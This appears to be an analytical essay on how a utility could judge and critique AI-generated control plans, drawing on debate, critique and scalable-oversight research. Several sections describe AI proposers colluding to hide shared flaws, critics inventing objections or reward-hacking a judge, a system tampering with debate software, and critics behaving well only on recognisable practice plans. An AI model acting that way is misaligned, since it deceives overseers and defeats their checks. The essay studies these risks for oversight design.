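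The the way the option to choose none is presented also affects what people choose. In 1981 Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later showed some of them a lineup. Some witnesses received instructions implying that the vandal was in the lineup, while others were told that he might not be and were given a way to say so. When he was absent, 78% of the unwarned witnesses picked an innocent person, compared with 33% of those who had been warned. When he was present, the warned witnesses identified him at least as often as the unwarned ones.

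However, a warning may sometimes reduce correct identifications as well as false ones. Steven Clark re-examined the research in 2005 and found that witnesses made more of both when the instructions pushed them to choose. A warning also doesn't solve the problem, since most witnesses in Wells's removal experiment chose someone even though they knew the culprit might be missing. A utility should tell its judge plainly that all the plans may be unacceptable, but it shouldn't assume that this will be enough.

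### A standard that moves

Judges may change how they use the option to accept none of the plans. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, including only contests between models that had not changed during that time.

About 17% of these votes over the whole period were "both are bad", and the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month when the same two models were compared. It rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes for a single winner showed no trend. People still agreed about which answer was better but became less willing to accept either.

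Chen and colleagues tracked voters by network address and found that part of the rise came from individual voters becoming harsher over time. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Better models had probably raised everyone's expectations. The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, subject and estimated difficulty of the questions, but the data didn't include the questions themselves, so they may have missed some increase in difficulty.

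A utility that asks for plans every year could see the same drift. If its engineers reject 20% of plans one year and 30% the next, the plans may be worse or the engineers may have become stricter. Chen and colleagues show that most of the drift disappears when they adjust for verdicts on other unchanged models from the same month. The utility could likewise slip a few old plans into each year's batch and check whether they get the same verdicts. It may have good reason to adopt a stricter standard, but it should do so deliberately. For example, a 4% risk that was reasonable when nobody could do better may be unreasonable once other utilities achieve 1%.

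### What it costs to refuse

Every judge who can refuse bad plans will also refuse some good ones. Suppose each round of proposals takes three months, half of the rounds include an acceptable plan, and the old controller has a 1% chance of failing each month. A judge who approves 80% of acceptable plans and no unacceptable ones will take 2.5 rounds on average to approve a plan, and the old controller has about a 7% chance of failing before then. If a stricter judge approves only 40% of acceptable plans, the average rises to five rounds and the chance of failure to about 13%. The stricter judge almost doubles the risk to residents without stopping any more bad plans.

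Judges may refuse too often because they favour whatever is already in place, a tendency that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. People also tend to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Many people would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10, and some only if it killed none. An engineer may feel the same way about new software, especially if they would be blamed for an outage after installing it but not for an outage on the old system. One check is to write up the old controller as a new proposal, without identifying it, and see whether the judge would approve it.

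After several refusals, the judge comes under pressure to accept a plan. Managers want a result, the proposers insist that they can't do better, and the judge has little to show for months of work. If the judge relaxes the limit by one percentage point after each failed round, from 1% to 2%, 3% and then 4%, plan A will pass unchanged in the fourth round. A proposer who expects this has more reason to keep resubmitting the plan than to fix it.

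Experiments on the "secretary problem" give some reason to worry that a judge would be impatient. Participants see candidates one at a time, can't return to one they have rejected, and try to choose the best. Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport found in 1997 that people tended to stop too early. The task rewards finding the best candidate rather than an acceptable one, so it is only a rough guide to how a judge of plans would behave.

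Relaxing the limit can be right if the old controller is getting worse, but the number of plans already refused is not a reason in itself. The utility can protect the judge by deciding before the first round how many rounds it will hold, what it will do if every round fails, and what evidence about the old controller would justify a looser limit.

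## What is a critic rewarded for under each rule?

A judge who may reject every plan still needs someone to find the faults. If that critic is an AI system, its developers have probably trained it to earn a reward, and the rule for choosing a plan affects which faults it is rewarded for reporting. A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates this.

### Rivals as critics

Suppose two proposers, Alice and Bob, each submit a plan to the water utility and may criticise either plan. A proposer gets 1 if the utility adopts their plan, 0 if it adopts the rival's, and t if it adopts neither. Alice's chance of winning is w, and Bob's is 1 − w.

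Under a forced choice, Alice's expected reward is w. If Bob's plan would flood a pumping station and hers wouldn't, she gains by saying so, because that raises w. Mentioning a flaw that both plans share, such as leaving out the old valve, doesn't change w, so she has no reason either to hide it or to spend her limited speaking time on it.

With an accept-none option, the judge might reject both plans on learning about the valve. Alice would then get t instead of w, so she gains from mentioning the valve only if t is greater than w. The same condition applies if the judge might not believe her. If the judge believes her with probability u, her expected reward is

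u × t + (1 − u) × w

which is more than w only if t is more than w. The table shows what each proposer gains or loses by convincing the judge of a shared flaw:

| Reward if no plan wins (t) | Alice, with w = 0.3 | Bob, with a 0.7 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

At t = 0, both proposers do best by not mentioning the valve. The accept-none option is worse than a forced choice in this respect, because under a forced choice they had nothing to lose by mentioning it. The judge can now reject two bad plans, but the two systems that know the most about those plans have a reason to hide why the judge should reject them.

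At t = 0.5, Alice gets 0.5 instead of 0.3 if she persuades the judge to reject both plans for a shared flaw, even if both plans are good and the flaw isn't real. With two proposers, whoever is behind has a chance of winning below 0.5, so they always gain when both plans are rejected. With eight evenly matched proposers, each has a 1 in 8 chance of winning, so even t = 0.2 would give all of them a reason to want every plan rejected. At t = 0.8, Alice and Bob could both do better by submitting bad plans than by competing to write a good one.

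The utility could fine a proposer for an objection the judge doesn't believe. If the fine is 0.1, Alice gains from objecting only when u × 0.2 is greater than (1 − u) × 0.1, which means the judge has to believe her more than a third of the time. The fine would deter her from inventing an objection the judge is unlikely to believe, but not a persuasive one. It also gives Bob no reason to speak, because he is ahead and loses from any rejection at t = 0.5.

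### When rivals gain from a truce

Two proposers may also agree to protect each other's plans. In a zero-sum debate, no such deal can benefit both sides. Irving and colleagues note that this remains true over many debates, because the debaters can't do better than treating each one as a separate game. An accept-none option with t = 0 removes this safeguard against deals, since both proposers lose when the judge rejects both plans.

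Suppose Alice and Bob are evenly matched, and each plan has a serious fault of its own. If the judge hears about only one fault, the other plan wins. If the judge hears about both, neither does. Each cell gives Alice's reward and then Bob's:

| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob exposes Alice's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Alice exposes Bob's fault | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If they meet only once, Alice should expose Bob's fault, because she gains if he keeps quiet and loses nothing if he doesn't. But if they meet every year, they can each earn 0.5 a year by not exposing each other's faults. If breaking this truce ends it for good, Alice gets 1 in the year she breaks it and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is always q, keeping the truce is worth 0.5/(1 − q) to her in total, which is at least 1 when q is at least one half. A utility that regularly asks the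 same two systems for plans would easily meet that condition.

Raising t makes the truce less attractive. At t = 0.3, the truce can last only if the chance of another round is at least 71%. At t = 0.5 it can't last, because Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to 1 whatever the judge decides. But t = 0.5 also rewards the weaker proposer for getting good plans rejected.

The proposers wouldn't need to agree explicitly, because training could teach both to stay silent if silence earns more reward. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies that the other can't refute. This is sensible for debate, but two copies of one model may also more easily predict that the other will stay silent.

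Irving and colleagues discuss how debaters might collude under a proposal to reward both when both seem honest. They point out that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could tell lies that agree with each other and both collect the reward. They also worry that a system could tamper with the software running the debate so that both sides win. These are thought experiments. Showing that AI proposers actually form truces over plans would require a different kind of test from the debate experiments run so far.

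### A critic with no plan of its own

An independent critic doesn't depend on either plan winning. Suppose the utility pays it r for each objection that the judge upholds, charges it c for each one that the judge dismisses, and pays nothing for silence. If the judge will uphold an objection with probability p, the critic's expected reward for raising it is

p × r − (1 − p) × c

If a critic earns r for a successful objection and loses c for a failed one, its expected payoff from objecting is positive when its chance of success, p, is greater than c/(r + c). With r = 1 and c = 3, the critic should object only when it has more than a 75% chance of success.

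If c is zero, the critic should object to everything. Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws in software, are often close to this case because the sender loses little when a report fails. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the project behind curl, a data transfer program, permanently closed its bounty after AI-generated reports drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In the simple game, a report with a 5% chance of success would break even if the charge for failure were one nineteenth of the reward. People running a real bounty would also have to consider honest reporters who can't afford the charge.

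A large charge suppresses useful warnings. If a wrong approval does 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, as in the earlier example, the judge should hear about any fault with more than a 5% chance of making the plan unacceptable. But with c = 3, a critic would not report a fault it had a 70% chance of proving. The utility has to set the charge by weighing missed warnings against the time its engineers spend on false ones.

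The critic's reward also depends on what the judge upholds, which may differ from what is true. Suppose the critic has found a real fault in the timing of the valves, but the fault is so technical to explain that the judge would uphold it only 60% of the time. The critic has also invented a security hole that the judge would uphold 80% of the time. With r = 1 and c = 3, reporting the real fault loses 0.6 on average, while reporting the invented one earns 0.2.

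A critic can earn even more from trivial objections. If the plan misspells the name of a valve and the judge is 99% likely to uphold a complaint about it, the complaint earns 0.96. Ten such complaints earn almost 50 times as much as one serious objection with an 80% chance of success. The utility could reward only objections to faults that would make the plan unacceptable by themselves, or give larger rewards for more dangerous faults. Raising the reward for a serious fault from 1 to 10 lowers the required chance of success from 75% to 23%, but it also gives the critic a reason to make small faults sound serious.

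An independent critic could lose its skill once the proposers learned to write better plans, because it would have few flaws to practice on. Irving and colleagues describe a similar training cycle in debate, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

### Rewarding the better plan or the exposed flaw

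A judge has to decide how much an exposed flaw should count. Irving and colleagues say that the behaviour of strong but imperfect debaters depends heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values making a better argument compared with exposing a flaw.

Suppose Alice claims that a contractor tested every valve in plan A, and Bob proves that no test took place. Plan A may still be safer than plan B. If so, a judge who honestly chooses the safer plan will choose A, and exposing the lie changes neither Alice's reward nor Bob's.

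An AI safety researcher raised this problem in 2020, arguing that judges who give their honest opinion at the end of a debate can train debaters poorly. Early in training, both debaters make so many false claims that catching one of them in a lie is weak evidence for the other's answer. Late in training, a judge may ignore the opponent's objections, having learned that the debater who answers first is usually right. The debaters can't count on the judge to punish a false claim at either stage.

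Under one alternative rule, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, which rewards debaters for claiming as little as possible. If they are adding up a long list of numbers, a debater who gives only the total offers the opponent much less to attack than one who also gives the subtotals. A proposer under this rule might leave the test results out of its plan.

One of debate's inventors replied that judges should favour a debater who supports a claim over one who doesn't. If the debaters disagree about part of an argument, they should spend the remaining time on it, and the judge should decide the debate on that part alone. He acknowledged it was still unclear how much a judge should infer from a debater's ability to defend a claim in a debate of a given length.

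For plans, the utility could avoid some of this difficulty by separating the reward from the decision. It could install plan A because it is safer, fine Alice for inventing the test and pay Bob for exposing her. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that a judge could punish misleading behaviour even if doing so leaves the original question unanswered.

They also consider graded rewards, because a debater who is losing may take desperate risks if only winning counts. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning honestly and a 20% chance of winning with a bold lie that Alice will probably expose. If only winning counts, he should lie. But if the judge gives him 0.5 for any win, −0.2 for an honest loss and −1 for a failed lie, his average reward is −0.13 for honesty and −0.7 for lying.

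In the version Irving and colleagues describe, the judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob gets the negative of that score. This makes the game zero-sum, so collusion is pointless. It also means the judge can't give both of them a bad score when both plans are unacceptable.

### Invented and trivial flaws

AI critics have raised false objections since the early experiments. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise, so it wasn't obvious that critics would keep up with the systems they were checking.

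Two years later, OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in computer code. People had inserted some of the bugs, so the trainers knew what the critic should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial complaints, though less often than ChatGPT did. People who worked with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

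Later models still make this mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently rejected correct code, and that more detailed instructions could make them report nonexistent errors more often. A utility that gave its critic a longer checklist might get more false objections as well as more real ones.

Training can make the problem worse if the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solutions were wrong. A weaker model voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that judged the solution correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The critic therefore gained from every vote it turned against a solution, even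 when the solution was correct.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7% when it trained with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one. Training with the critic also made it much harder for the solver to learn to fool the judge. The researchers admit that a word limit can prevent a critic from making a good argument clearly. That would be a serious problem for plans, where explaining a fault in the timing of the valves may take several pages.

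This experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. If the critic had been attacking plans, its nearly perfect record in the early runs could have looked like proof that the plans were bad.

### A critic that can agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer. In the prompts for the programming tasks, both participants were told that they could win together if the solution was correct and the critic agreed, or lose together if it was wrong and the critic missed the mistake. The critic was also told that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct.

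The experiment shows how models behave when a prompt describes these payoffs. Models trained on the payoffs may learn to behave differently, but the experiment did not include such training.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In each of five pairings, a strong model played both the proposer and the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposer's answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how much the judge's F1 score changed when it heard a debate instead of only the proposer. F1 is a measure of accuracy that here gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The critics' error rates are calculated from the study's counts.

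| Proposer and critic | Task | Wrong answers the critic accepted | Correct answers it rejected | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% | −0.2 points |

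The critics missed real faults much more often than they invented them. When they missed a fault, they had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within it. The prompts may have encouraged this, since they told the critic to agree if a solution was reasonable. In the same way, a critic could carefully check every pipe on the proposer's incomplete map and still miss the utility's old valve.

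Some of the invented faults were persuasive. In one programming task, the critic worked through a correct program line by line but left out a step that reduced a counter, so it reached the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty calculation. Objections like this were more common in programming than in the puzzles, where a judge could check an invented rule against several worked examples. Plans are probably more like programs in this respect, because few plans come with worked examples.

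Critics clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the improvement fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so some of the improvement depended on how they worded those instructions.

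In the gpt-oss pairing, hearing a critic made the judge do less work. Among its correct verdicts, the judge had checked the answer for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. In one case the critic correctly identified an input on which the program would fail. The judge dismissed the objection by describing a line of code that didn't exist. (An AI reviewer estimated how often judges checked their answers, and the researchers hadn't yet compared its labels with human ones.)

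A second statement from each side rarely changed the verdict. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first response, so a utility might gain more from one independent review than from a long argument. But this test used models that had already finished training. In the Google DeepMind experiment, adding a rebuttal during training helped compensate for a weaker judge.

The researchers also found that a critic could do harm with true statements. They had earlier used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and later found on review that 57% of the tasks had a problem. Some of the automatic tests rejected correct programs, so a critic could truthfully say that a correct program would fail its test. Similarly, if a utility's written limit accidentally counts planned maintenance as an outage, a critic could get a good plan rejected with an accurate objection.

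The study has only five pairings, so its explanation of when critics help is a hypothesis. The researchers hope to use debate for long-term planning, but they tested it only on tasks with an answer key.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

A judge can be accurate even when an AI system gains nothing by being honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever the system says. In the paper's tests, one model that could choose which answers to defend chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A trusting judge would therefore usually have been right, even though the model would have received the same reward for lying.

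Their benchmark therefore measures how much more an AI system earns by arguing for the true answer than for a false one. It runs the same question twice and assigns the system a different answer each time. Suppose the judge gives the true answer an 80% probability when the system defends it, and gives the false answer a 60% probability when the system defends that. Honesty then has an advantage of

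ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) ≈ 0.29

The experiments used a different scoring formula, which works out to twice the difference between the two probabilities, or 0.4 in this example. A score of 0 means honesty has no advantage, and the maximum score is 2.

| Procedure | Advantage of honesty | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides without hearing an argument | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
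| Judge questions one consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Two-sided debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate did best, and questioning a single consultant did worst by a wide margin. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, which is a concern for a utility that plans to check a proposal by asking its proposer many questions. But debate added only 7 to 9 percentage points to the advantage honesty had when the judge heard no argument.

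The experiment was small, with 100 school mathematics questions, debater models from 2024 and one judge, GPT-4o mini. The researchers told the models which answer to defend, so the scores estimate what honesty would earn but don't show that a model would learn to be honest. They also warn that an average can hide rare disasters, and recommend checking the questions where honesty has the smallest advantage. For a utility, one plan that rewards its proposer for hiding a dangerous fault could matter more than a hundred that reward honesty.

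Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest extending their measure by rating answers for quality instead of marking them true or false. A utility could then use old plans of known quality to compare a proposer's reward for a safe plan with its reward for a dangerous one.

A similar test for critics would have to let them say nothing. Suppose a critic gains 1 point when the judge upholds an objection and loses 3 when the judge rejects it (r = 1, c = 3). Reporting a real fault that the judge upholds 60% of the time scores −0.6 on average, and inventing one that the judge upholds 40% of the time scores −1.4. The honest report scores 0.8 higher, but the critic does better still by saying nothing.

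### Checking objections afterwards

A critic's reward can depend more closely on whether its objections are true if part of the reward is based on what the utility learns after the judge's ruling. The invented story about a security hole, which the judge would uphold 80% of the time, earns the critic 0.2 on average. If the utility tests a randomly chosen tenth of the objections that the judge upheld and penalizes the critic for any that prove false, the story's average reward becomes negative once the penalty exceeds 2.5.

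It is harder to reward a critic for reporting a real fault when the judge struggles to understand it. The judge dismisses the objection about the timing of the valves 40% of the time, so the critic loses 0.6 on average by raising it. Suppose the utility tests some dismissed objections and, when a test proves the critic right, refunds the charge of 3 and gives the reward of 1. It would have to test 37.5% of dismissed objections for the critic to break even. It could test fewer if it gave a larger bonus to critics that the judge had wrongly overruled.

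Waiting for an outage is a poor substitute for such tests. If the judge dismisses a warning and the utility installs the plan, a later failure may prove the critic right. But if the judge believes a false warning, the utility never installs the plan and never learns that it was safe. Rewarding critics based on outcomes therefore does little to discourage false alarms that the judge believes.

Some researchers reward critics according to whether their advice leads to a better answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that this made critiques more helpful but did little for the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and could cause training to collapse. It fixed this by first training the critic directly on that ability. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a critique counts only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.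 Without that check, a vague critique could get credit for a correction the other model made by itself. Both methods require knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which a utility usually can't know about a revised plan.

Testing can help where more argument doesn't. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some whose job was to refute false reports, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. A utility can similarly settle an objection about a sticking valve by operating the valve. If the objection is that its staff will struggle with the new software during a winter storm, the utility could run a drill, but that wouldn't settle the matter.

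The utility could also plant known faults in practice plans and reward the critic for finding them, much as CriticGPT's trainers did with code. This would give the critic practice at finding faults even if the proposers rarely made mistakes. Each batch should also include sound practice plans, so that the critic is penalized for inventing faults. The real plans would have to look like the practice ones, because a critic that could tell them apart might be careful only with the practice plans, where the utility can check its answers.

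## In what order should plans be compared and checked for acceptability?

Once the critics have finished, the water utility can either check every plan against its 1% limit and then compare those that pass, or compare the plans first and check only the winner. A judge who compared the plans on risk and never made mistakes would find an acceptable plan in either order, if there was one. If the judge does make mistakes, checking every plan gives unsafe plans more chances to be wrongly approved, while comparing first can eliminate the only safe plan.

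### Five unsafe plans

Suppose the utility receives five plans, all of them unsafe, and its check wrongly passes each one with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the check rejects all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At least one plan therefore passes with probability of about 0.41, and the comparison that follows can only choose among unsafe plans.

If the utility compares the five plans first and checks only the winner, the probability of installing an unsafe plan is 0.1, provided the comparison and the check go wrong for unrelated reasons. If confident writing sways the judge both times, the comparison picks the most confidently written plan, which is also the one most likely to wrongly pass the check. The winner can then pass if any of the five could, so the probability rises back towards 0.41.

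For cases in between, suppose the comparison and the check each rest on a noisy impression that follows a bell curve, and the two impressions have a correlation of 0.6. An unsafe winner then passes about 26% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured correlations of this kind in 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which approved or rejected items such as short programs and solutions to mathematics problems. The average correlation was about 0.6 between open models from different families, and the median was 1.00 when the same model voted again on the same items. If the same holds for plans, a utility that has one model compare the plans and then check the winner gains little over checking all five.

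The lower figure also depends on stopping after one failure. If the winner fails and the judge moves on to the runner-up, then the third plan and so on, all five may be checked, which brings the figure back to 0.41. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) uses a similar rule to pick worked examples for a language model's prompt, accepting the first candidate that reaches a threshold and otherwise reporting that none is good enough. This saves work when good candidates are common, but it doesn't protect against a batch with no good ones.

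### The safe plan that loses the comparison

Now suppose one of the five plans is safe. The check passes it 90% of the time, and the judge would pick it out of all five 60% of the time, or more often if the check has already removed some rivals. The table assumes independent errors and a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons:

| Result | Compare first | Check first | Check, compare, check again |
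|---|---|---|---|
| All five unsafe: installs an unsafe plan | 10% | 41% | 4% |
| One safe: installs the safe plan | 54% | 85% | 77% |
| One safe: installs an unsafe plan | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| One safe: installs nothing | 42% | 7% | 23% |

Comparing first misses the safe plan almost half the time, mostly because the plan loses the comparison and nobody ever checks it.

If installing nothing counts as neutral, the better order depends on how often a batch contains no safe plan and on how the harm of an unsafe installation compares with the benefit of a safe one. If half of all batches contain no safe plan, checking first is better only when the harm is smaller than the benefit. If only a tenth of batches contain no safe plan, checking first is better as long as the harm is less than about four times the benefit. For software that keeps water running to a hospital, the harm is probably much larger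 than that.

The procedure in the last column needs at most one more check than checking first. It installs fewer unsafe plans than either simple order and finds the safe plan nearly as often as checking first does. But the improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the final check makes different mistakes from the first one.

### A check with its own evidence

A second AI model judging the same text will often repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Other language models repeated 96% of those errors, compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. Handing Jev's uncertain cases to another model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds.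 The models were judging essays, chatbot replies and exam answers.

Using better models may not reduce the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

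The utility would do better to check the winning plan using evidence that the comparison didn't use. If the judge compared written plans, the checker could run the new software on last winter's pump records or time the backup controller. The checker shouldn't know why the plan won, and preferably shouldn't know that it won.

### More plans, stricter evidence

With the same 10% error rate, false acceptances grow quickly with the number of unsafe plans that the utility checks. The last column gives the error rate per plan that would keep the total at 10% or less:

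| Unsafe plans checked | At least one passes | Error rate needed per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% |

The last column is 10% divided by the number of plans. This division works even when the errors are related, because the chance that at least one error occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. With more plans, the utility keeps its 1% limit on risk but demands stronger evidence that each plan meets it.

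Requiring stronger evidence that a plan is safe also rejects more safe plans. Suppose the check scores of safe and unsafe plans each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and safe plans score 2 points higher on average. A pass mark that lets through 10% of unsafe plans also lets through 76% of safe ones. If the utility raises the mark until only 2% of unsafe plans pass, only 48% of safe ones pass.

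Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this tradeoff on a program that learned to classify types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, a language model suggested up to eight changes, and scores on the same 2,000 test cases determined whether one was kept. Over 30 runs, keeping whichever change scored best resulted in 75 changes that did not really improve the program, about a fifth of those kept. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among the 1,600 possible comparisons resulted in no such changes, but accuracy rose by only 2.35 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' method also resulted in none, and accuracy rose by 7.02 points. Their method allows more error in early rounds and tells the language model only whether a change was kept, never the score. With 10,000 test cases, the gains were closer, at 6.90 points for the equal division and 7.19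 for their method.

A utility that keeps asking for new plans faces the same growth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then used a longer set to check which programs were correct. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and kept trying on the hard ones. The increase was gradual for some models, including Code Llama. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main test. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed this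 on three sets of programming problems.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of passes that are false:

(1 − α) × ε / ρ

Here α is the share of plans that are acceptable, ε is the chance that an unacceptable plan passes, and ρ is the share of all plans that pass. Suppose ε is 10% and every acceptable plan passes. If half of all plans are acceptable, 9% of the plans that pass are unacceptable, but if only 2% are acceptable, 83% are. A plan that passes after forty others have failed therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at the start, because the failures suggest that few plans are acceptable.

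### Fixing the threshold before the plans arrive

A judge who has already seen the plans can adjust the limit to suit a favourite without noticing. Setting the limit beforehand prevents this, and it is possible because the right limit depends on what mistakes cost, not on which plans arrive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) derives such a rule for automated decisions. If a wrong action costs Cₑ and sending the case to a person costs Cᵣ, the system should act only when its probability of being right exceeds

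1 − Cᵣ / Cₑ

If a review by engineers costs £20,000 and a wrong installation costs £2 million, the system needs to be at least 99% sure that an installation is right before skipping the review. The proof assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 99 out of 100 decisions rated 99% are right. A judge may be calibrated for plans in general but not for the winners of comparisons, since a plan often wins because the judge has overrated it.

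A fixed cut-off is also of little use if the judge changes. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), researchers chose a cut-off for a language model that predicts the outcomes of actions, then trained the model on pairwise comparisons without changing the cut-off. Wrong refusals rose from 1.7% to about 13%, but the model wrongly allowed nothing. Choosing a new cut-off on separate examples removed the disadvantage. The utility should therefore fix its risk limit in advance but recalibrate the check whenever it changes the judge.

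### Public procurement

Governments have long combined the two judgments when they buy things. A public body normally publishes its minimum requirements and ranking criteria before bids arrive, rejects bids that don't meet the requirements, and ranks the rest by price or by both price and quality.

European law allows part of the check to come later. Under *Rules Applicable to Contracts*, part of the EU directive on water and other utilities, a buyer in an open competition may examine the bids before checking that the bidders are suitable, but it may not award the contract to a bidder who fails the suitability criteria. This saves the buyer from examining every bidder's accounts, but by the time officials look at the winner's papers, they know how much money they would lose by rejecting that bidder. The parallel rules for other public bodies require officials to do the late check impartially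 and transparently.

The procedure has weaknesses that also matter for plans. If only one company bids, there is no other bid to compare, so the decision depends entirely on the minimum requirements. A bid is also only a promise, so a company can win by bidding too little and then do poor work or ask for more money. A proposer's claim of a 0.5% outage risk needs the same suspicion as a very low price.

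### Drug approval

Drug regulators turn comparisons into judgments of acceptability by choosing what to compare a drug with. A drug that beats a placebo has some effect, regardless of what other drugs exist. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration normally expected two convincing trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in each trial, it succeeds in both about once in 1,600 attempts. But a company that runs five trials of such a drug has a 0.6% chance of at least two successes, almost ten times as high, so the regulator also needs to know about the failed trials.

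When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by less than a margin fixed in advance. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains how regulators want companies to set this margin. One limit preserves part of the old drug's effect, typically at least half, and another is the largest loss of effect that doctors would tolerate. The company should use the narrower of the two, though a wider margin would make the trial smaller and cheaper.

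The danger is a gradual decline called biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients and the first drug cures 80%. If each successor keeps only half of its predecessor's advantage over the placebo, the next three drugs cure 65%, 57.5% and 53.75%. Each has passed its trial, but the last is only 3.75 percentage points better than the placebo.

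That is a worst case, because a drug exactly at the margin normally has only a 2.5% chance of passing. But *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance can rise to 8–10%, since switching makes the two groups look more alike. Any sloppiness that blurs a difference has this effect. *Through the looking glass* points out that a trial that can't tell an effective drug from an ineffective one will usually fail to show that a new drug is better, but may still show that it is no worse. Likewise, a judge who can't tell plans apart would find every proposal as good as the utility's reference plan.

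The study of margins examined registered and published trials and concluded that the choice of margin does not prevent an average loss of effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that some comparisons of stents and valves would have accepted a new device with more than 1.5 times the risk of the existing one. It also describes dissolving scaffolds that passed as non-inferior on early blood clots. Longer follow-up found more clotting than with ordinary stents, and Abbott stopped selling its version in 2017.

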